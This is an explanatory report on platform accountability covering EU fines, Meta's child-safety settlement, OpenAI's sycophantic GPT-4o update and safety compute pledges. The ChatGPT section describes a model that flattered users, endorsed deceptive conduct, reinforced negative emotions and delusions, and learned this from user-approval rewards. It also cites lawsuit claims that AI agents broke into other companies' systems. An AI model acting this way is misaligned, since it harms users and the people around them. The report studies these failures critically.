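By early December 2026 the Commission had fined three companies, starting with X, formerly Twitter. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that X's paid blue checkmark misled users and that its advertising archive was unreliable. X also obstructed researchers who wanted data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The other two fines, against the shopping platforms Temu and AliExpress, concerned illegal products.

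| Company | Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120m | Misleading checkmarks, poor advertising archive, obstructed access to data |
| Temu | May 2026 | €200m | Poor risk assessment |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550m | Poor risk assessment and too little action against illegal products |

The fines against X and Temu were for failures of transparency, design and documentation. Only the AliExpress fine also covered a failure to reduce harm. None of the three was for hate speech or other harmful posts.

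Several pending cases could change that pattern. In July 2026 the Commission found that Facebook and Instagram broke the law through addictive features such as infinite scrolling, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). In November it announced a preliminary finding against TikTok, and in December another against Meta over scam advertisements.

A platform can avoid a fine by making binding commitments. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's promise to let users reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) adds that Meta will no longer ask users for a legal explanation or urge them to consult a lawyer first. Meta will probably receive more reports as a result and will have to pay people or run AI systems to review them.

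Enforcement is slow. The Temu fine came 19 months after the Commission opened the case. In July 2026, the Commission accepted changes that X had proposed (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). But X is asking an EU court to annul its fine, with support from the US Justice Department (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The chance of a successful appeal weakens the deterrent further.

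### Does the money go into paperwork?

Critics of such laws fear that companies will spend on documents and neglect the harder work of prevention. To see when they would be right, suppose a company that does nothing has a 60% chance of paying a €200 million fine. A convincing risk report costs €2 million and cuts that chance to 10%. Prevention costs another €50 million and cuts it to zero, but this saves the company only €20 million in fines on average.

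The report costs much less than the €100 million it saves in expected fines. Prevention would then save only another €20 million, less than it costs, so the company pays only for the report. If the regulator also tested what happens on the platform, and a good report without prevention left a 50% chance of a fine, prevention would save €100 million and be worth paying for.

In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok, an AI chatbot built into X, to undress real people in photographs, and it produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot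 had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

This shows that a platform can file its reports every year and still miss a serious danger, and that mandatory audits don't necessarily catch the omission. It doesn't show that paperwork took money away from prevention, because X seems to have neglected both. The case of scam advertisements on Meta's platforms doesn't show this either, because the Commission criticised both the company's risk assessments and its protective measures. The critics would have better evidence if a company's reports improved while its prevention team shrank.

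Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president, said that "risk assessments are not box-ticking exercises". Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how the Commission used tests by an independent organisation, which bought products on the site, instead of relying on Temu's own account. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could choke a child.

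In the AliExpress case, the Commission looked at staffing directly. *EU fines Chinese company AliExpress €550m over sale of illegal goods* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the company had not properly assessed whether it had enough people to review suspicious listings and had overstated how well its detection systems worked. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it had invested substantial resources in assessing and reducing risks (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). A company that expects such questions has a reason to hire reviewers, or at least to be ready to explain why it doesn't need more.

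The fine against Temu also led to demands for more than a better document. Under a plan the Commission accepted in October 2026, Temu will measure whether its safeguards reduce the risk of illegal content and examine the limits of its moderation (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). In a second case, the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's measures against illegal products are themselves inadequate (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

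A platform's moderation of hate speech is harder to test this way. A laboratory can establish that a toy is dangerous, but people disagree about which posts are hateful, and an outsider who sees only what is still online cannot tell what the platform removed. The study that found so few removals on Twitter needed a record of the original tweets and a way to check them months later. X's fine for obstructing researchers matters because, without such data, the Commission would struggle to prove that a platform employs too few moderators to deal with hate speech.

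## Meta's 2026 child-safety settlement

A law such as the Digital Services Act binds every large platform, whereas a lawsuit usually binds only the company that loses or settles it. If that company has to limit how long people use its product, its users may spend that time on competitors' products instead. On 26 August 2026, Meta and most American states announced a settlement meant to address this problem. Meta must restrict teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram and pay the states about $12.7 billion over ten years. If YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions and make payments of their own, Meta must pay about $5.3 billion more and tighten its limits.

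The states filed the main lawsuit in October 2023, accusing Meta of encouraging compulsive use by children and teenagers, misleading the public about the risks, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta admits no wrongdoing, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The state attorneys general and Meta had negotiated for more than two years, according to their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), but they settled only in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the day they filed it, as MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports.

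### Fixed and conditional terms

The table gives the terms that depend on the competitors, as Meta (2026) describes them.

| | If YouTube and TikTok stay out | If both join |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's payments over ten years | $12.7bn | $18.0bn |
| Default daily limit for under-18s | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram together | One hour on each app |
| Default night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
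| How long Meta must keep both limits | Five years | Ten years |

Teenagers need a parent's permission to turn off the daily limit, and direct messages don't count towards it. The stricter version changes less than it seems to because it limits each app separately. A teenager who spends two hours a day on Instagram alone would lose an hour, but one who splits the two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook would lose nothing.

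Other terms apply whatever Meta's competitors do. Meta must mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, offer a feed that its algorithms don't personalise, and get better at detecting users who lie about their age. It must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). This term affects staffing most directly because, like the German deadline for complaints, it requires Meta to have enough reviewers or AI systems for busy days. But a manager could spend less and still meet the target by leaving the hardest tenth of the reports until last.

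The $12.7 billion goes to the states rather than to this work, and they can spend it on young people's online safety or, as Meta puts it, "other state priorities".

News reports gave the total as either $17.1 billion or $18 billion. The smaller figure covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta's figure of $18 billion also includes a separate deal with Texas worth more than $1 billion. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) puts the multistate deal at $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion, so $4.9 billion of it is conditional. Meta says $5.3 billion of its total is conditional, which suggests that part of the Texas payment also depends on the competitors. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) gives a third figure, up to $16.7 billion, for the Oakland lawsuit alone. The remaining $0.4 billion of the multistate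 deal may be for the Cambridge Analytica data scandal of 2018. MLex (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general said the total included a payment for it.

### The judgments before it

Meta had already lost two cases about young users that year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Meta's $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever*). In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and awarded $375 million in penalties. In August, a judge there added $567 million after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance similar to air pollution.

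In the other case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive products. The jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child. It held Meta 70% responsible and Google, YouTube's owner, 30%. Her claim was the first of nearly 2,500 in the same group of cases.

New Mexico has about 0.6% of the American population. If every state won as much per resident, Meta would owe roughly $150 billion, not far from the $200 billion that the states' lawyers had signalled as a target in Oakland. Ignoring income lost to the time limits, a certain payment of $12.7 billion is better than a risk of losing $150 billion if the chance of losing is above 8.5%. The comparison is rough, because the New Mexico case was partly about sexual exploitation and other courts might award much less. But it explains why Meta would pay so much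 to settle claims it denied. Spread over ten years, the fixed payment is about 2% of Meta's 2025 profit each year.

The timing also suggests that liability changed what Meta was willing to do. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) notes that newspapers had reported since 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers. Meta added several safeguards in the following years, but it did not accept court-enforceable limits until a trial was under way and its chief executive was due to testify.

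### Teenagers who switch apps

In its *Open letter to TikTok and YouTube to join us in supporting teens* (2026), Meta justifies involving its competitors by saying that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". The claim serves Meta's interests, but it is plausible, since adults in the browser experiment also spent more time elsewhere when their usual sites changed.

An invented example shows why this can stop every platform from acting. Platforms A and B each earn $10 million a month from teenagers. A daily limit costs a platform $2 million because teenagers spend less time online. If the other platform has no limit, some teenagers move there, which costs the first platform another $2 million. A limit is also worth $3 million to the platform that adopts it, through fewer lawsuits and a better reputation. The table shows what each platform ends up with, in millions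 of dollars.

| | B sets a limit | B sets no limit |
|---|---|---|
| A sets a limit | A 11, B 11 | A 9, B 12 |
| A sets no limit | A 12, B 9 | A 10, B 10 |

Platforms A and B both do better when both set a limit than when neither does. But each gets $1 million more by not setting one, whatever the other does, so neither sets a limit.

An assurance contract can solve this problem. Each party makes a promise that binds it only if the others make the same promise. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target, and some AI companies have made safety promises that depend on what their competitors do. If platform A signs and platform B refuses, A isn't bound and still gets 10. If both sign, both get 11, so signing can help A and can't hurt it. The contract works because a platform that refuses to sign no longer gains the other's teenage users.

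Meta's settlement lacks that feature. Its two-hour limit applies even if no other platform joins, so YouTube and TikTok are already in the position of a platform whose competitor has acted alone. In the example, they get 12 by staying out and 11 by joining, minus whatever they pay the states. Only Meta's extra payment and stricter limits depend on other platforms joining.

### Who gains if competitors join

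Meta's own incentives pull in opposite directions. If YouTube and TikTok join, fewer teenagers will leave Facebook and Instagram for them. But Meta will pay an extra $530 million a year on average, and it will have to accept stricter limits for twice as long. Let R be the yearly income Meta keeps because fewer teenagers leave, and T the yearly income it loses through the stricter and longer limits. Meta gains overall only if

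R − T > $530 million

That is about 0.26% of Meta's 2025 revenue, so a fairly small shift of users could be enough, although American teenagers bring in only part of that revenue. Meta may also like the idea of its competitors paying. According to Meta, YouTube and TikTok would each have to pay $5.3 billion, but Ortutay and Chan understood the matching sum to be $5.3 billion split between the two.

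Meta's accounts give a hint of what it expects. It planned to record an expense of about $10 billion for the agreement. If it pays the fixed part in ten equal yearly instalments, starting in a year's time, their value today at 5% interest is

$1.27 billion × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) / 0.05 = about $9.8 billion

The expense is therefore close to the value of the fixed part alone. This is weak evidence that Meta is not counting on its competitors to join, because Meta may have set aside some money earlier. The open letter cost Meta almost nothing, and it makes competitors look less responsible than Meta if they refuse.

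The states have the clearest financial reason to want YouTube and TikTok to join. By Meta's account, they would collect $5.3 billion from each company and another $5.3 billion from Meta, so the conditional money rewards states for pursuing Meta's competitors. About $194 million of North Carolina's share is conditional, and the state's attorney general said he would be "happy to take them to court", according to Axios' *Meta settlement gives social media its Big Tobacco moment* (2026).

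The bounty also makes the states tougher negotiators. Half of Meta's conditional payment, about $2.65 billion, depends on each competitor. Suppose TikTok offered $4 billion and a two-hour limit. Accepting would bring the states $4 billion, but a deal on the full terms would bring them $5.3 billion from TikTok and, once YouTube had also joined, $2.65 billion from Meta.

Under a different design, Meta's payment could fall from $12.7 billion to $10 billion if both competitors joined. Meta would then have a financial reason as well as a competitive one to help bring them in, for example by sharing its age-checking technology. The states would still gain $7.9 billion from the competitors joining, because they would lose $2.7 billion from Meta and collect $10.6 billion from the others. They would gain $15.9 billion under the actual terms, which may explain why the states preferred those terms.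 The actual terms also let the attorneys general announce a larger total than Meta may ever have to pay.

### What YouTube and TikTok would get

The main benefit of joining is avoiding a lawsuit by the states. An expert quoted by Scientific American thought this gave the two companies "every incentive to join". *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) makes a similar argument and adds that refusing would probably cost them millions in legal fees. Saving millions would not justify paying $5.3 billion, so the decision depends on the risk of a large judgment.

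If a competitor expects losing to cost as much as Meta's fixed payment, joining is worthwhile only if its chance of losing is above 42% (5.3/12.7). If losing would cost $50 billion, the threshold is about 11%. Both thresholds would be higher if they included the income lost to a one-hour limit.

YouTube has reason to take the risk seriously after the Los Angeles verdict. The New Mexico awards against Meta total $942 million for one small state, and they may have raised both companies' estimates of what a court could order. But the case against Meta relied heavily on its own research and messages, and the states may not find equally damaging documents elsewhere. TikTok settled a children's privacy case in 2026 for only $400 million, according to Fortune (2026).

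Meta's settlement leaves individuals and school districts free to sue. A similar deal for YouTube or TikTok would probably do the same, so signing one would not necessarily end their legal problems. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of the companies, reports that Google, TikTok, Snap and Meta settled the first federal school-district case in May. The next such case is due for trial in January 2027.

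YouTube and TikTok also have a good reason to wait. The case against Meta took almost three years to go from complaint to trial, so a competitor that holds out can keep its teenage users for years and still settle when a trial approaches, as Meta did. Each competitor may also wait for the other, because if YouTube accepts a one-hour limit alone, its teenage users can go to TikTok. The states could remove this second reason by offering the two companies a true assurance contract, under which neither has to pay or impose a limit until both have signed. Teenagers could still move to Snapchat, since Meta's description of the conditions covers only YouTube and TikTok.

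Google and TikTok did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment on the day of the settlement. On 4 September Calvert still thought they might not adopt Meta's terms.

### Audits and objections

An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years. JURIST reports that the auditor can examine company data and systems, question staff, and report to a committee of attorneys general, with summaries for the public. This gives the states better evidence than a risk report written by Meta. But most of the terms last ten years, so Meta will have to follow them for about five years after the last audit. Those terms will include the stricter time limits if the competitors join.

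Meta says the agreement will also set up an independent research foundation to study teenagers' well-being using data from users who consent. Its findings would be a public good, as useful to TikTok or a regulator as to Meta. They may be less reliable for heavy users, the teenagers who matter most, if those users are less willing to share their data.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, doubts that the settlement changes enough. Its *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) argues that many of the terms repeat state laws or features Meta already claimed to offer. Even so, a court can now enforce features that Meta could previously have weakened or withdrawn.

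EPIC's stronger objection is that Meta can keep using data about teenagers' behaviour to hold their attention, because the non-personalised feed is optional. A time limit reduces how much Meta can earn from a teenager in a day, but Meta still earns more from every extra minute until the teenager reaches the limit. The limit may even encourage Meta to show more ads per minute. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, likewise think the deal could help Meta by bringing its competitors under the same rules while leaving its recommendation business largely intact.

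Calvert lists further criticisms, including that age checks threaten privacy and that the deal is "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning Meta has helped write rules for its competitors. Some critics also say the US Constitution's protection of free speech would prevent a legislature from imposing some of the changes. If they are right, the states need each company's agreement to those changes because they cannot impose them on every platform by law.

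## ChatGPT's April 2025 update

Social media companies hold people's attention mostly with posts that other people wrote, but a chatbot developer can train its chatbot to write in whatever way keeps people talking. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

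OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is much more detailed and describes how OpenAI released the update despite doubts among its own testers.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, at a time when some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The updated model had praised users too much, encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a risk to mental health.

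### How approval became a training signal

Late in training, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to many prompts, and OpenAI scores each reply with several reward signals. These reflect, for example, whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Developers often get such scores from a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements. People compare pairs of replies, and the reward model learns to give each reply a score r so that the chance of people preferring reply A to reply B is

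1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If people choose a flattering reply over an honest one 60% of the time, the flattering reply scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, higher. Training rewards that difference repeatedly, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering reply to a correct one.

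The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply wins when

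0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which happens when w is above one-third. Suppose two changes each raise w by 0.2, starting from zero.

| Changes made | Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Either one | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

An engineer who tested each change separately would find that the model still tended to answer honestly. Only a test for flattery in a model with all the changes combined could reveal the problem.

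### What OpenAI tested before release

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing them with everyone else. OpenAI judges these trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI therefore relied partly on user approval both to train the model and to evaluate it, much as developers used Perspective to filter training text and to score the finished models.

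Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable figures rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before release, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health.

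Cost probably doesn't explain the gap. A tester can give a model the same essay twice, saying once that she wrote it and once that she dislikes it, and compare the feedback. OpenAI could easily have paid for thousands of these comparisons. Acting on a bad result would have been harder, because OpenAI would have had to delay or drop an update that users liked. It had figures for approval and use but none for the harm that flattery might do, so it based the release decision on the figures it had. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this pattern when an employer can measure only one of two tasks, and the pattern can arise even if nobody wanted a sycophantic chatbot.

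A larger A/B test would not have solved the problem. Suppose flattery contributes to a serious mental health crisis in one user in 100,000 each week. Among 500 million users, that is 5,000 people a week. A one-week trial with 50,000 users would have a 61% chance of including none of them (e^(−0.5)). Even if it included one, the case might look like a success on the usual measures, since someone who believes that only ChatGPT understands him may rate it highly and use it for hours.

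OpenAI also said that people had used ChatGPT much less for deeply personal advice a year earlier. This more innocent explanation may account for the lack of a compulsory sycophancy test, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI gave favourable usage figures more weight than its testers' doubts.

### Growth targets and safety staff

A New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, later found more evidence that usage figures mattered. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the spring model was too eager to keep conversations going. The company overruled the team after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. In its own account, OpenAI says only that users liked the model, but return visits measure engagement rather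 than approval.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries' investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describes enormous pressure on OpenAI to justify its valuation and the billions of dollars it needed from investors. It also reports that the company's investigators searched users' conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material, but did not yet search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As with the German deadline for complaints, the law made the company spend staff time on one kind of harm and left it to decide whether to spend any on the others.

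According to The Decoder, the reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how common such crises are, because reporters hear about only some of them. They also don't prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, since some of these people may have become ill anyway.

Growth remained a target after the April update. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year, Platformer reported. In December the chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over the growing popularity of Google's Gemini and told employees to concentrate on ChatGPT. These decisions came too late to explain the April release, but they suggest that the pressure behind it continued. OpenAI said in its second account that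 it already gave people's welfare significant weight when preparing releases and planning research, but had reviewed its models' general behaviour less rigorously than other safety risks.

Florida alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o for only one week before its original launch in 2024, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. These allegations concern the 2024 launch rather than the April 2025 update, but if a court accepts them, they will show that OpenAI put the launch date ahead of safety testing.

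### Would users punish flattery?

Some people expect the market to correct sycophancy, because users who want accurate answers will leave a chatbot that flatters them. The April update partly supports this argument. Users noticed the change within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update before any court or regulator had acted. Business customers also have good reason to object to sycophancy, since a model that praises faulty code will soon cost them money.

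Experiments suggest that users are much less likely to object when the flattery concerns their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 AI models with people who gave advice on the same situations. The models endorsed what the user had done 50% more often than the people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

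The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or a more critical AI reply. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, people who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

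Part of the harm falls on someone who isn't using the chatbot. If a man decides not to apologise to his sister after ChatGPT takes his side, it hurts her too, but only he can press the thumbs-down button. So even a user who is happy with the advice may be a poor judge of whether it did any good.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot and considered it unbiased. Their preference is limited evidence that people want flattery, because many who dislike arguing with a chatbot might be content with a neutral one. Their judgement about bias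 is more worrying, because users who don't recognise flattery can't penalise companies for it.

These experiments measured people's reactions after brief use, and some users may learn over months that a flattering chatbot gives bad advice. OpenAI relied partly on this idea when it first responded to the April failure by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice users can check, such as how to fix a program, but it will help less with beliefs nobody tests, because a person can remain satisfied with a false belief for years.

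In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The company said the new model gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%, and acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. Many of GPT-4o's keenest users were so upset at losing it that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers, as Futurism's *What Obsession?* recounts. Those users may have valued its warmth more than its flattery, and they were probably a small minority, but they were paying customers asking for the more sycophantic model.

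Companies therefore probably lose business when a chatbot's flattery is obvious or quickly leads to a serious mistake. They have much less commercial reason to remove subtle flattery about a user's relationships, talents or political views.

### Tests and safeguards added afterwards

In its second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to try some updates with volunteers first. OpenAI made these promises within a week of withdrawing the update and before any of the wrongful-death suits were filed, so embarrassment and concern for users explain them better than liability does.

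Later safeguards are harder to attribute to one cause. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. A later OpenAI post on sensitive conversations describes how ChatGPT now looks for signs of risk that build up over a conversation. In August 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual content. Florida had sued by then, and Meta settled with the states over teenagers that same month. Legal pressure would explain the emphasis on minors well, since minors feature prominently in the lawsuits. But OpenAI also had more evidence of harm by then, and a company that cared only about its users might have done much the same.

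Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found in October 2026 that some of the new protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe version. OpenAI would lose its teenage users under that restriction, but it can keep them if it adds safeguards instead.

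### The lawsuits

Seven more private lawsuits followed the Raine case in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In December, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son had killed her, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Of these cases, hers is the clearest example of an externality, because her son was using the chatbot and she was not.

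On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, alleging that it told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of failing to control AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

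The table shows the main cases at the beginning of December 2026.

| Who is acting | Main complaint | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals and families | Defective product, negligence, wrongful death | 33 suits coordinated before one judge in San Francisco |
| People affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada | Failure to tell the police about the alleged shooter | Seven victims' families sued in April 2026; 30 more complaints in September |
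| Florida | Concealing serious risks | Filed in June 2026 |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | Deceiving consumers about safety, especially children's | Filed in October 2026 in eight state courts |
| 42 states, led by New York | Product safety and privacy | Investigation |

The count of 33 comes from Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the information on the Canadian complaints comes from Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The coordinated cases began with GPT-4o but are no longer limited to it. The Lebanese boy, who was 15, died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired that model.

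A central question in the San Francisco litigation is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, OpenAI may have to pay for harm from a defective design even if it took reasonable care, which would give it a reason to look for dangers that nobody has yet identified. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If that argument succeeds, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence, and OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. That standard might have been fairly easy to meet in April 2025, when few developers had a compulsory sycophancy test.

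The states avoid much of this dispute by relying on consumer protection law. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares their approach to New Mexico's case against Meta. The eight states have about 7% of the US population, so if they won as much per resident as New Mexico, OpenAI would owe roughly $11 billion. The comparison is as rough here as it was for Meta. The states also want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves.

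OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. Like Meta, it wants rules "that apply to the entire AI industry", not just to one company. It will probably also argue that the US Constitution protects ChatGPT's replies as speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis.

A deception suit penalizes a company for delivering less than it promised. OpenAI can avoid that by making ChatGPT safer, but also by promising less. Such suits may also discourage openness. PPC Land reports that Florida quoted OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become too supportive in its complaint, so a company that expects to be sued may describe its next failure more vaguely. Courts could reduce that risk by setting lower penalties for companies that disclose a problem promptly and higher ones for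 those that conceal it.

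## Computing power for safety research in AI companies

Testing a chatbot for flattery takes little computing power, but some safety research needs the same scarce chips that train new models and answer customers' questions. For example, to find out whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, researchers have to train and run both many times. While they do, the company can't use those chips for other training experiments or to serve paying customers. In 2023, OpenAI promised a specific share of its computing power to safety, and in 2026, Anthropic published a measurement of the share it used for safety.

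### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never came close to receiving that much. They said the team got its compute through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more between those reviews. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that put the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

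Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever had left two days before Leike. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

The pledge was hard to enforce because nobody had defined it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or a percent or two for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year. If its computing power grew at that rate, OpenAI could have kept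 its pledge in full by giving safety a fifth of the 2023 amount, which would be 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and 0.25% after four.

The incentives help explain why it didn't. A pledge improves a company's reputation and attracts researchers as soon as it is announced, but keeping it means setting aside chips that other teams want every quarter. Outsiders had no way to check the allocation. Office politics probably mattered too. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence once Altman returned, though one said the shortage had existed from the start.

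After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted to test models under development more rigorously and put less emphasis on theories about how to make future models safe. That may be a sincere judgement about which research works, but it also favours research that helps OpenAI release its next product. It doesn't explain why managers refused the team's requests while the pledge was still in effect.

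### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. It published the estimate on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together.

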